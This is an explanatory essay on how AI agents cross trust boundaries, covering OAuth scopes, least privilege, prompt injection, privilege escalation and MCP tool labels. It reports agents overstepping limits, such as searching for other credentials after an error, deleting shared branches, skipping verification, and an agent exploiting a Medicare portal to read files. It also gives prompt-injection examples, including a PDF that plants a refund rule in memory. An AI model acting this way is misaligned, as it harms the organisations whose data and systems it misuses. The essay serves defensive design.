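# Trust-Boundary Crossings in AI Agent Systems

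## How agents hold and use authority

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. On its own, a language model only produces text. Tools can turn that text into actions such as querying a database, editing a record or sending an email, and each action needs somebody's permission. Agents get that permission through the existing passwords, keys and access rules of systems built for employees and conventional programs.

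A trust boundary separates what one party has permitted from what another has, or content of different trustworthiness. An agent can cross one through steps that each look ordinary. It may change a record in a session meant for lookups, resume a stalled task under a stronger credential, or let a sentence in a customer's message determine where an email goes. These crossings can happen without a break-in because of what passes between the model, the software around it and the services it uses.

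### One turn of the loop

Suppose an online shop has given its staff a support assistant. An employee asks it whether the parcel for order 1182 has left the warehouse.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, starts by assembling a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent does this. The prompt is a list of the developer's instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's message. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight it should carry. A tool definition gives the tool's name, description and arguments, but the model never receives the tool's code.

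The model then produces either an answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests `get_order` with the number 1182. The request is only structured text, so nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

The harness can then run the call, block it, or pause and ask a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode with fewer interruptions. In that mode the harness lets through read-only tools, edits inside the project folder, and calls that match narrow rules the user has already set, such as permission to run code formatters. It drops broader rules known to let the agent run any code, such as blanket access to the command line. It sends the remaining calls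 to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the user authorised the action.

A check like this exists only where somebody has built it. In the basic five-step loop in Anthropic's guide, the model requests a tool call, the application runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. None of the steps is a permission check. A harness that does check may not cover every tool. The sandbox in OpenAI's agent, which restricts access to files and the network, applies only to the agent's own tool for running commands. Bolin notes that tools a user adds from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. When the model's provider runs a tool itself, as Anthropic does with web search, several calls can run before the developer's application receives anything.

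If the harness allows the call, it sends a request to the shop's order service with a credential attached. The service checks the credential and, if it accepts it, returns the record. The harness adds the record to the prompt as text and queries the model again. Anthropic's interface labels the record as a tool result but places it inside a user message. So any text a customer typed into the order's delivery notes reaches the model in the same prompt as the employee's question.

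The loop continues until the model writes an answer instead of another tool call. Bolin calls everything from question to answer a turn, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The employee's next message begins a new turn, whose prompt includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns. A ticket that the assistant read at nine in the morning may still be in the prompt at noon, unless the harness has replaced the history with a shorter version to save space. A session consists of the conversation and the tools and credentials that the harness supplies to it.

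### Principals, credentials and scopes

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose permission counts. In their 1975 computer security tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define the principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. In the example, the principal is the shop. The employee acts for it, within the part of the shop's permission that the job includes. A customer who writes in has a say over her own data but not over how the shop runs its systems.

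A credential is a token, key or password that a service accepts as proof of permission. People used to let a program act for them on a web service by giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The program has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs. The owner cannot limit how long the access lasts or what it covers, and cannot revoke one program's access without changing the password for all of them.

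OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token. The data's owner approves a program's request, an authorisation server issues a string of characters that stands for specific permissions and a set lifetime, and the program presents that string to the service that holds the data. In the shop, the harness presents the token, so the model doesn't ever need to see it.

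A token's scopes are the named permissions attached to it. OAuth does not prescribe a list of scopes, so whoever runs the authorisation server chooses the names. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft meant to succeed the 2012 standard, describes a program that only needs to read a user's data. The program requests a read-only scope and receives a token that cannot be used to update anything. The support assistant has such a token, with the scopes `tickets:read` and `orders:read`.

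The scopes limit the assistant's token to reading tickets and orders, but an agent's authority is wider than the scopes of one token. It is everything the agent can bring about with the tools and credentials it can reach, whether or not anyone intended it. Saltzer and Schroeder make a similar point with a user named O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever get at the file, one must check whether he has access today, whether he can change the rule that says who has access, whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. Similarly, an agent that can read a file containing a key can also do everything the key allows.

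*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this growth of authority through tools as one of six root causes of insecurity in agents. An agent acts with its user's privileges, so a small mistake about what its instructions are can lead to a data leak or an unintended payment, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake would only write a wrong sentence. Security researchers call a program that misuses its authority through such a mistake a confused deputy.

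### What the service can check

The request to the order service names the record and includes a line with the word "Bearer" followed by the token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion to Hardt's standard with the same main title, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove anything further.

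The service validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request. If the token has expired or the owner has revoked it, the service should respond with error 401. If the token is genuine but its scopes are too narrow, the service should respond with error 403 and the code `insufficient_scope`, and it may name the scope the request needs.

This exchange doesn't include the reason for the call. The employee's question, the ticket and any reasoning the model produced all stay on the harness's side. Suppose the assistant fetches order 1182 today because an employee asked about it, and again tomorrow because of an instruction in a stranger's ticket. The two requests can be identical, and the service will return the same record both times.

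OAuth is designed so that the authorisation server evaluates the access policy when it creates a token, as Hardt and colleagues explain. If the token itself represents the access it allows, the service then only has to validate it, without keeping its own copy of the policy or consulting a central server at each request. This seems reasonable for a conventional program. A program that displays orders does the same thing every day, so whoever approved its token could know in advance how the program would use it. But an agent chooses its calls as it runs, partly based on text written after the token was issued.

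One way to tighten the check, mentioned by Hardt and colleagues, is to use tokens that work only with a further credential belonging to the client, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. This gives the service better evidence of who is calling, but no evidence of the reason for the call. A service can also apply rules to the content of a request, such as a ceiling on refunds. The ceiling limits the harm a bad call can do, but a bad call below it still goes through.

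### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protecting information, two of which apply directly to agents. The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

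Giving an agent a read-only token for a lookup task is an example of least privilege. The principle is harder to apply when an agent's task keeps changing. The developer of a payroll program can list what it needs for its one job, but a support assistant gets a new job with every message, so its developer is tempted to grant whatever any of those jobs might require. According to Xu and colleagues, tool use becomes riskier when permissions are broader or last longer than the task requires.

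Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude from it that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An access token closely resembles such a remembered result, which is one argument for giving it a short life. They also conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Agents cause the most difficulty with this second requirement. The order service can establish that a request came from the assistant's harness, but not whether the idea for it came from the employee or from a ticket. The harness might be able to establish this, but only if it tracks where each piece of text came from.

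Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material that contains instructions and follows them as if its user had written them. This is possible because a model typically receives instructions and data in one stream of text and, as Xu and colleagues explain, cannot reliably tell the two apart.

### The support assistant

The assistant has four tools. The session token does not govern all of them.

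| Tool | What it does | Credential behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | Finds and returns customers' messages | Session token, scope `tickets:read` |
| `get_order` | Returns the record of an order | Session token, scope `orders:read` |
| `update_order` | Changes an order, for example its delivery address | Session token, which has no scope for this |
| `send_email` | Sends a message to any address | The shop's mail account, which the harness holds |

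The developer included `update_order` because staff would eventually want it. If the call is made with the session token, the order service will refuse it.

The harness also lets the assistant open the files in its working folder, where the shop keeps its returns policy and reply templates. The same folder contains a configuration file with an administrator key, which a contractor left there after installing the shop's software. Nobody intended the assistant to have this key, but the order service accepts it for any operation on any order.

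An agent could plausibly go looking for tokens it was not given. Anthropic describes a case from its internal incident log in which an agent met an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking for permission, the agent began searching environment variables (settings that a computer makes available to running programs) and configuration files for other tokens.

Someone files a ticket under a customer's name, asking the shop to email her complete order history to a new address. The request may be honest, since people do change their email accounts, or it may come from somebody who wants to know what she buys and where she lives. The message would read the same either way, and a polite request is enough, without hidden commands or clever formatting.

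The employee asks the assistant to deal with the open tickets. The assistant can read all of them and look up every order they mention. If it tries to change an order, it will get a 403 error, but retrying with the administrator key will work. It can also use the mail account to send an order history to any address.

All of that concerns what the assistant is able to do. The employee's instruction was too vague to settle whether it is allowed to change an order, use the key, or choose where to send an email based on the ticket's text.

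## What counts as crossing a trust boundary

A crossing is a step after which an agent acts in a domain or relies on a source that its task did not authorise. The domain is an authority domain, a set of resources and operations that one principal's permission governs. The shop's order records form one domain, and a rival shop's records form another. No employee of this shop could give the assistant access to the rival's records, because a task can authorise only what the person setting it has the right to permit.

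Whether an action crosses a trust boundary depends on the task the assistant was given, not on what its credentials allow. If an employee asks only for a delivery date and the assistant uses an administrator key to make a change, that is a crossing, even though the key permits it. If the employee asks the assistant to correct an address and gives it a token for that purpose, the correction is not a crossing, even though it changes a live record.

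The words "on the word of a source" cover cases where the assistant is allowed to act in the domain, but the instruction came from someone with no authority to give it. The assistant may read tickets and send emails, but if it chooses where to send an order history based only on a ticket's text, it has let a stranger decide something the shop should decide. It could instead tell the employee that a ticket contains a request to send the history to a new address, which would be ordinary work because she asked it to read the tickets.

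### Crossings and irreversible actions

An action is irreversible if nobody can practically restore the earlier state. This depends on things like backups and who has seen the data, while whether an action crosses a trust boundary depends on permission. A crossing can therefore be reversible, and a permitted action can be irreversible, though the two properties are easy to confuse because the worst cases have both.

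| What the agent does | Crossing? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its own account an administrator role that staff can revoke | Yes | No |
| Deletes its own scratch file, which has no backup | No | Yes |
| Emails customer data to an outside address without permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edits a version-controlled project file, as its user asked | No | No |

An agent that grants itself the administrator role crosses a trust boundary at the moment of the grant, before it has used the role for anything, because nobody authorised it to set its own permissions. Staff can revoke the role in a minute and return the account to its earlier state, but this doesn't reverse what the agent did with the role in the meantime. For example, if the agent changed delivery addresses and the warehouse shipped the parcels, revoking the role doesn't recover them.

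Deleting the scratch file, by contrast, is not a crossing. The agent made some notes while sorting tickets and deleted them at the end. The deletion can't be undone, but it didn't require anyone's permission. This holds only if the file really was the agent's own. Anthropic's list of honest mistakes an agent can make includes believing that a branch of a code repository is its own when it isn't. Deleting that branch would be a crossing, even though the command might look the same.

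An email to an outside address fails on both counts, because the recipient keeps a copy whatever the shop does next. The edit to the project file passes on both, because the user asked for it and version control keeps the earlier versions. Anthropic says it lets such edits skip the classifier in its auto mode because people can review them through version control.

Different controls deal with the two problems. Backups make deletions reversible, while permission checks determine whether they are allowed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists human confirmation of high-impact, hard-to-reverse actions among the defences for tool use. Requiring confirmation only for those actions would miss the administrator role, because staff can revoke it. Anthropic's default block rules are wider. Some concern permanent loss, such as mass deletion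 of cloud storage. Others concern searching stored credentials for a working token, or passing data to a service the user did not name. Another rule stops the agent from modifying its own permission settings, which would catch the administrator role.

Irreversibility matters most when the instruction is vague, because a wrong guess about what the user meant can't be undone. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's stated reasons for blocking this are that the request was vague, that the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and that the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine. Only the last reason bears directly on whether the deletion crossed a trust boundary.

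### "Every call was permitted, so the whole was permitted"

Suppose the assistant reads the customer's ticket, looks up her orders and mails the complete history to the new address. It uses only the session token and the shop's mail account. Afterwards someone defends it by pointing out that no system refused any of the calls. Written out, the argument is:

1. The services and the harness permitted each call.
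2. If they permitted a call, the shop authorised that call.
3. If the shop authorised each call, it authorised what the calls did together.
4. So the shop authorised sending the history.

In this example, the systems did permit each call. But if a tool has no check, "permitted" only means that nothing blocked the call.

The inference from "permitted" to "authorised" is weaker, because the service checks the request against a credential that someone issued before the ticket existed. If acceptance by the service counted as authorisation, the contractor who left the administrator key in the folder would have authorised every change to every order.

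The defender can give up this premise and still argue that the employee, if asked in advance, would have approved each kind of call: reading tickets, looking up orders and writing to customers. That leaves open whether she approved of the result.

In the failure Chu calls *semantic privilege escalation*, an agent makes a sequence of tool calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Each call's effect, effect(aᵢ), is individually authorised, but the compound effect of the sequence, effect(a₁ ∘ a₂ ∘ … ∘ aₙ), exceeds the intended scope. The sign ∘ means that the calls are composed, so a later call can use what an earlier one returned. The agent exploits no software flaw, and an access control system that evaluates each call separately can't detect the problem.

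In the shop, it is harmless to look up an order history that stays inside, or to write to an unfamiliar address only to ask the customer to confirm her change of email. The harm comes from putting the order history in that email. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier, similar attack on Android that neither of the two apps involved could carry out alone. One app reads Gmail credentials and passes them to the other, which has internet access and sends them out.

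I think the objection that there was a single bad call is partly right. Described in full, the last call was "send this customer's order history to an address taken from an unverified ticket", and the employee never approved that.

A check that covered the whole call and the source of its contents would catch this email. But tracing the source requires looking back at the lookup and the ticket, so the check is no longer limited to a single call.

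The same holds for amounts. Suppose the shop lets the assistant refund up to £50 at a time for damaged goods, and the assistant makes ten refunds of £45 on one £60 order. Each refund is under the limit, and the overpayment is visible only when someone adds them up.

The relevant history can span more than one session. Chu constructs a hypothetical case about a help-desk agent with long-term memory. A customer attaches a PDF to a ticket, and tiny text in the PDF tells the agent to remember to approve this user's future refunds above $500 without verification. The agent stores this instruction while summarising the ticket. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the note as background and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Both sessions look routine in the logs, so a checker with a complete record of the refund session could still miss the cause.

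### Who decides the intended scope

Chu's definition depends on an "intended scope", which people rarely write down. The employee typed something like "deal with the open tickets". If nobody can say what she intended, it is hard to see how anyone could show that the assistant exceeded it.

Ji and colleagues give a more exact definition, but it has the same problem. For a user's request q, they define T_q as the minimal set of actions required to fulfil it, including tool calls and messages to other agents, together with their arguments. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action outside T_q. They concede that T_q is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance". An oracle is an imagined source that always has the right answer, so no real system can run the test as stated.

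Their definition is also very strict, because it covers any action outside the minimal set, even an assistant opening the returns policy twice. Few people would call that a security failure. An unnecessary lookup inside an authorised domain wastes time, but it doesn't cross a trust boundary.

The best reply to the objection is that nobody needs all of T_q. The shop can declare in advance which domains the assistant may enter, which effects it may have there, and where it may send things. In Chu's example, the agent may never email an address outside the user's initial contact list, and the software aborts the plan if the agent tries. Anthropic's auto mode has a setting called the environment, where users list the web domains, storage buckets and internal services that count as inside. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository in use.

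The shop could declare that the support assistant may read tickets and orders but not change them, and may send order details only to the address already on the customer's account. The email to the new address then fails immediately. The harness only has to compare two addresses, and it doesn't matter whether the person who wrote the ticket was honest.

But a customer who really has changed her email account gets the same refusal, and somebody has to handle her case. Declarations also don't settle every case. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent queried a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. A rule that allows the agent to cancel jobs would permit this. A rule limited to the user's own jobs would protect everyone else's, but the agent could still cancel the wrong one of the user's jobs.

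There has to be a default for whatever the declarations leave out. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who writes "can we fix this?" has asked a question and hasn't told the agent to fix anything. This default will sometimes block steps that the user would have approved, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to infer consent from silence. Some cases will remain unclear under any rule, but no plausible reading of "deal with the open tickets" includes using an administrator key that a contractor forgot to delete.

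### Whether a crossing needs an attacker

Much of the security literature on agents is about attackers. Ji and colleagues propose a mandatory access control system, which enforces fixed rules on an agent's actions. To limit the scope of their work, they assume that agents escalate their privileges only when external adversarial input prompts them to. All five escalation routes they study begin with hostile or untrusted input, such as a malicious user, a poisoned tool result or an unverified third-party agent.

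Their definition has no such restriction. An agent that independently takes an action outside T_q has escalated, whether or not an attacker is involved. Chu's treatment has the same gap between definition and threat model. The survey classifies semantic privilege escalation as an attack by an external or semi-trusted party, but the definition doesn't require such a party.

Anthropic starts from the dangerous action and gives four possible causes:

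- Overeagerness. The agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. The support assistant might use the administrator key because an order needs correcting and the session token doesn't work.
- Honest mistake. The agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as one set aside for testing.
- Prompt injection. Planted instructions redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
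- Misalignment. The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says that it does not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates each model it releases for it.

Prompt injection is the only kind of crossing that requires an attacker. In Anthropic's log, one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster, and another tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a production database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness. In another case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with a flag that skips verification.

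Anthropic describes several crossings that involved no attacker. These are one company's accounts of its own models, so they don't show how common each cause is across the industry, but even one genuine case is enough to show that crossings don't require an attacker. A filter that looks for planted instructions can't catch these cases, because nobody planted any. Anthropic's answer is to block the dangerous action whatever its cause.

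### The Medicare portal

A public incident from June 2026 shows that an agent can cross a trust boundary by reading. An internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

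OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in an email that the model then found it could submit commands through the portal's public reporting page and the server would run them without a login. That let the model read parts of the server's internal program files and settings and list files. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access.

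None of these accounts involves an attacker. OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", according to a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the models had accessed government websites in ways nobody had directed them to.

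Of Anthropic's four causes, overeagerness seems to fit best. Based on the published facts, the agent was still working on the question it had been given, and Anthropic reserves misalignment for an agent with a goal of its own. OpenAI did call its wider investigation a review of "misaligned model activity" in a statement to Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The agent's reasoning could point to a different cause, but neither OpenAI nor the government has included it in these accounts.

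The label may matter less for the law. Australia's government has accepted a recommendation to require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The portal exists to let people read statistics, and an agent researching medical spending had good reason to use it. Reading the server's program files was the same type of operation on the same machine, but it was in a different authority domain because the government had opened the statistics to the public but not the files. OpenAI could not have authorised the agent to read the files either, since they weren't OpenAI's. The server carried out the agent's instructions anyway, so this is a real case in which a system's acceptance of a request was not evidence of its owner's permission.

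This case differs from semantic privilege escalation because the agent exploited a vulnerability and some of its requests had been refused. Those refusals clearly marked the edge of the domain. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks were "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and that it found a way around them.

Other boundaries on reading are harder to locate. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI says it notifies organisations of possible security vulnerabilities even when it is unclear whether they meant the information to be public. When a file is left open on a public server, perhaps only its owner knows whether that was intended.

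The Medicare agent read program files that the government had never given it access to, which was enough to make the incident a crossing. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back, showing that it could write to the server.

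## From reading to writing

A read-to-write escalation is a crossing in which an agent whose task was to observe a system changes it. The Medicare agent did this when it left a test file on the server, even though the file was tiny. To catch these escalations, a harness has to identify which steps are writes, and tool names don't reliably show this.

### What counts as a write

*Human-in-the-loop for every write tool*, an article by Chi for the software vendor Archestra, gives a rule of thumb based on the verb in a tool's name. A tool called get, list, search, read or fetch is probably a read, and one called send, create, update or delete is a write that needs a person's approval. If closing the browser tab would undo the action, it was a read. Chi admits that a search can have side effects. The rule also relies on the judgement of whoever named the tool.

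It is safer to go by effect. A step is a write if it leaves something in the world different from how it would otherwise have been. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, use this idea in their definition of an overeager action. They write A for the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and Σ for the state of the environment, which includes files, running processes, network connections and stored code history. An action op is overeager if

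op ∉ A, and either ΔΣ_write(op) ≠ ∅ or ΔΣ_read(op) ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅.

An action counts as a crossing, regardless of the tool's name, if the prompt did not authorise it and it either changed something or read from a place on a predefined list of sensitive locations, such as the folder that holds login keys.

Taken literally, a test based on effects would classify almost every action as a write, because most servers log each request they receive. It seems reasonable to ignore records a system keeps for its own use, as long as the agent doesn't choose what goes into them.

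That condition matters when an agent fetches a web page and appends a customer's order history to the page's address. Although this is called a fetch, it also puts the order history on a stranger's machine, because the site's owner can read the full address in the server's log. Anthropic's tests of auto mode included attacks that embedded credentials in web addresses.

Database queries that look read-only can also have side effects. A query that begins with `SELECT` normally just returns rows, but it can call a function that does more than read data. For example, `SELECT cancel_order(1182)` could return one row and cancel the order. A filter that allows every query beginning with `SELECT` would allow this one too.

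Saving a draft is also a write, because it adds something to the mailbox, and a colleague who finds the draft might send it. Saving a draft is usually harmless, and an employee who asked for a reply has authorised it. Classifying an action as a write doesn't determine whether it needs approval.

Notes in an agent's long-term memory are harder to judge because their effects come later. In Chu's hypothetical case of the planted refund instruction, saving the note changed no order and sent no money, and the fraudulent refund came six weeks later. The agent will read the note again while working on other tasks, for other customers, perhaps with other credentials, so the harness should treat saving it as a write to all of those later sessions. A harness that treats memory as the agent's private scratch space might let such notes through. The best time to check the note is when it is saved, because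 the ticket that prompted it is still in view. One simple precaution is never to accept a remembered note as permission for anything.

An agent that edits its own permission settings may change only one line in a file and no business records. As with a note left for a model to read later, the effect is delayed. But the model may ignore the note, whereas the harness will apply the new settings every time. If the settings file is in the project folder, a harness that allows all edits in that folder will also allow this one, unless its developer has made an exception.

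### How a lookup turns into a change

Vague requests are one reason agents cross from reading to writing. In the "clean up old branches" case from Anthropic's log, the agent first listed and matched branches, which changed nothing, and then deleted branches, which was a write. Nothing marked the switch, because the same program lists and deletes branches, and the agent took the names to delete from the list.

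The user's request to clean up called for some kind of write, since it meant removing something. But she left the agent to decide which branches were old enough to delete and where to delete them. The agent chose the shared server, extending a cleanup of one person's files to a resource that other people might be using.

Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 harmless tasks in two versions, identical except for a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the passage raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action by 12 to 17 percentage points for each of three models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. When asked to tidy a folder of five files, including the only copy of some production credentials, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five.

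The researchers picked those 76 tasks by hand, and they treat the result as an upper bound. In a larger set, where they also varied the wording, the files and the distractions, the difference shrank to 2.6 points for the one model they checked. Stating the scope seems to help, but perhaps not by much in ordinary use.

The harness made a larger difference. On the main set of 500 tasks, Qu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. They had switched off Claude Code's permission checks, so the comparison doesn't reflect how people normally use the two products. OpenHands' figure also leaves out runs that timed out. Still, across the three models, OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code, so its low rate doesn't appear to come from doing less work.

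A second cause is a tool that can both read and write. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server offer tools to any compatible agent. Its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), includes the example of `execute_sql`, which takes a database query as its argument. An agent given this tool to read data can also use it to delete data, unless the database blocks deletion. Tools that change outside systems also rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

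Sometimes the problem is that a service doesn't offer the narrow permission a task needs, or makes it hard to find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that was asked to set up read-only access to billing. The agent tried to use a cloud role that grants full administrative control over the whole account, and the auto mode classifier stopped it.

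Anthropic doesn't explain why the agent chose that role, perhaps because it was certain to work. Checking only whether the new user could read the bills would have missed the error, because the role allowed that as well as deleting everything in the account. Checking whether the original user had asked for a write would have missed it too, since granting any role is a write and they had asked for a grant. The classifier caught the error by comparing the access requested with the access the role would have given.

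Finally, an agent may make a change while trying to repair an error. The MCP specification recommends passing a tool's errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This works well for a date in the wrong format, but a service's refusal, such as "you don't have permission", can reach the model in the same form. In another case from Anthropic, an agent's upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

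When auto mode blocks a call, the harness adds an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. A 403 error from a service typically includes no such instruction.

### The corrected address

A customer writes to the shop: "Where is order 1182? I'm at 14 Mill Lane and nothing has come." The employee asks the assistant to find out. The assistant calls `get_order`, which shows that the parcel will leave the warehouse tomorrow, addressed to 41 Mill Lane.

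That answers the question, but the assistant has noticed that the house numbers don't match. It tries to help by calling `update_order` and gets a 403 error.

It then tries `get_order` again. The tool's description mentions only returning a record, but its arguments include an optional address. The developer added this for the packing staff, who wanted to look up an order and fix its address in one step. If a call includes an address, the order service saves it and then returns the record. The service requires only the `orders:read` scope, because whoever wrote the rule based it on the operation's name. The assistant fills in 14 Mill Lane, and this time the call succeeds. The assistant tells the employee that the parcel leaves tomorrow and that it has corrected the address.

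The customer may well be pleased, but 41 could be the right number and 14 the typing error, or the person who wrote the ticket might not be the customer. Even if the new address is right, the assistant has crossed a trust boundary, because the employee only asked where the order was. The assistant could have told her when the parcel would leave and that the two addresses differed, and let her decide.

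Hidden writes like this one occur in real tools. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language model to compare their descriptions with their code. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%). Most of these misdescribed the tool's purpose, often by promising more than it could do. Another 24.8%, or about 470 tools, had undeclared side effects, which included leaking data and using excessive resources as well as changing something.

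One tool was described as running queries "safely" on a salaries database, but its code ran any statement it received and made the changes permanent. Another, described as converting a "local" PDF file, uploaded the file to an outside service.

The researchers checked 400 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model was wrong about 8 of the 200 tools it had flagged and 5 of the 200 it had passed. Since it passed about 15,000 tools in all, the true number of mismatches is probably somewhat higher than 1,907.

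### Why a read-only label is only a hint

MCP distinguishes reads from writes through annotations, which are labels that a server can attach to each tool. According to a post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), the four annotations cover whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged (`readOnlyHint`), whether its changes can be destructive, whether it is safe to call twice with the same arguments, and whether it deals with outside parties. If a label is missing, the client (the program that connects the agent to the server) should assume that the tool writes, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and deals with outside parties.

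The server's author writes both the label and the code, and the protocol has no step that compares them. A dishonest author can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes the user's files. The label can also be wrong by mistake, since the shop's developer might have labelled `get_order` as read-only and added the address argument a month later without updating the label.

For this reason the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

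Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during its design how a client could use a flag it can't trust. One answer is that a company can trust the labels on servers it runs itself and use them to decide which calls may skip a confirmation prompt. A label from an unknown server can still be useful if it makes the client more careful. Believing such a server when it marks a tool as destructive leads at most to an unnecessary prompt, whereas wrongly believing `readOnlyHint` could lead to lost files.

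Even an accurate label may be too coarse, because it applies to the whole tool, while the tool's effect often depends on the arguments. `execute_sql`, for example, can run a query that reads data or one that writes it, so the only safe label is the one for its worst case. A group within the project plans to consider whether servers should determine some annotations when the tool is called.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Missing labels would be safe if clients assumed the worst, as intended, but clients vary in how strictly they do this, according to the project's blog post.

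In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that annotations were widely used but too coarse to support the guarantees they wanted. They didn't call the tools, so their count doesn't show how often the annotations are true. The 9.93% figure from Shi and colleagues doesn't show this either, because they tested descriptions, not annotations.

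### Ways to stop a reading session from writing

The blog post recommends leaving guarantees to deterministic controls. Several are available, and each has its own gap.

| Control | What enforces it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate read and write tools | The harness, which withholds the write tools | Side effects inside a read tool, and other routes to the same service |
| Database role without write permission | The database | Functions that run with their owner's rights |
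| Read-only replica | The replica, which refuses changes | Functions that act outside the database |
| Sandbox with a read-only file system | The operating system | Changes made over the network |
| Staged changes | The software that holds them until a later step commits them | Calls that bypass the staging area, and outsiders' reactions to anything released early |

Separating the tools is usually the easiest option to set up. An MCP server can help by listing only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. The closest example of this that *Model Context Protocol* found in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users have turned on.

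*OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that do more than the user's request entails, found that exact permission lists substantially reduced these extra actions without lowering task completion. It treats this result as an upper bound, because someone has to know in advance which tools the task needs. That's realistic for a fixed job like finding parcels, but not for an open-ended request like "deal with the open tickets".

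Withholding `update_order` from the shop's assistant would have prevented one error message and changed nothing else. The developer would also have to remove the address argument from `get_order`, or have the service require a write scope whenever that argument is present.

Restricting the database is stronger because the restriction applies whatever the tool's name, description or label. A database role is a set of rights attached to a login. If the role used for order lookups can only read the orders table, the database will reject an ordinary attempt to save a new address. The restricted role has to be the one the order service uses for lookups. Restricting the assistant's own login would achieve nothing, since the assistant never contacts the database directly.

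Some databases let a function run with its creator's rights, so `SELECT cancel_order(1182)` might still cancel the order. A replica, which is a copy of the database that takes changes only from the original, rejects the cancellation. However, a function that sends an email could still send one. The replica may also lag slightly behind the original, so a query might return an old address if someone has just changed it.

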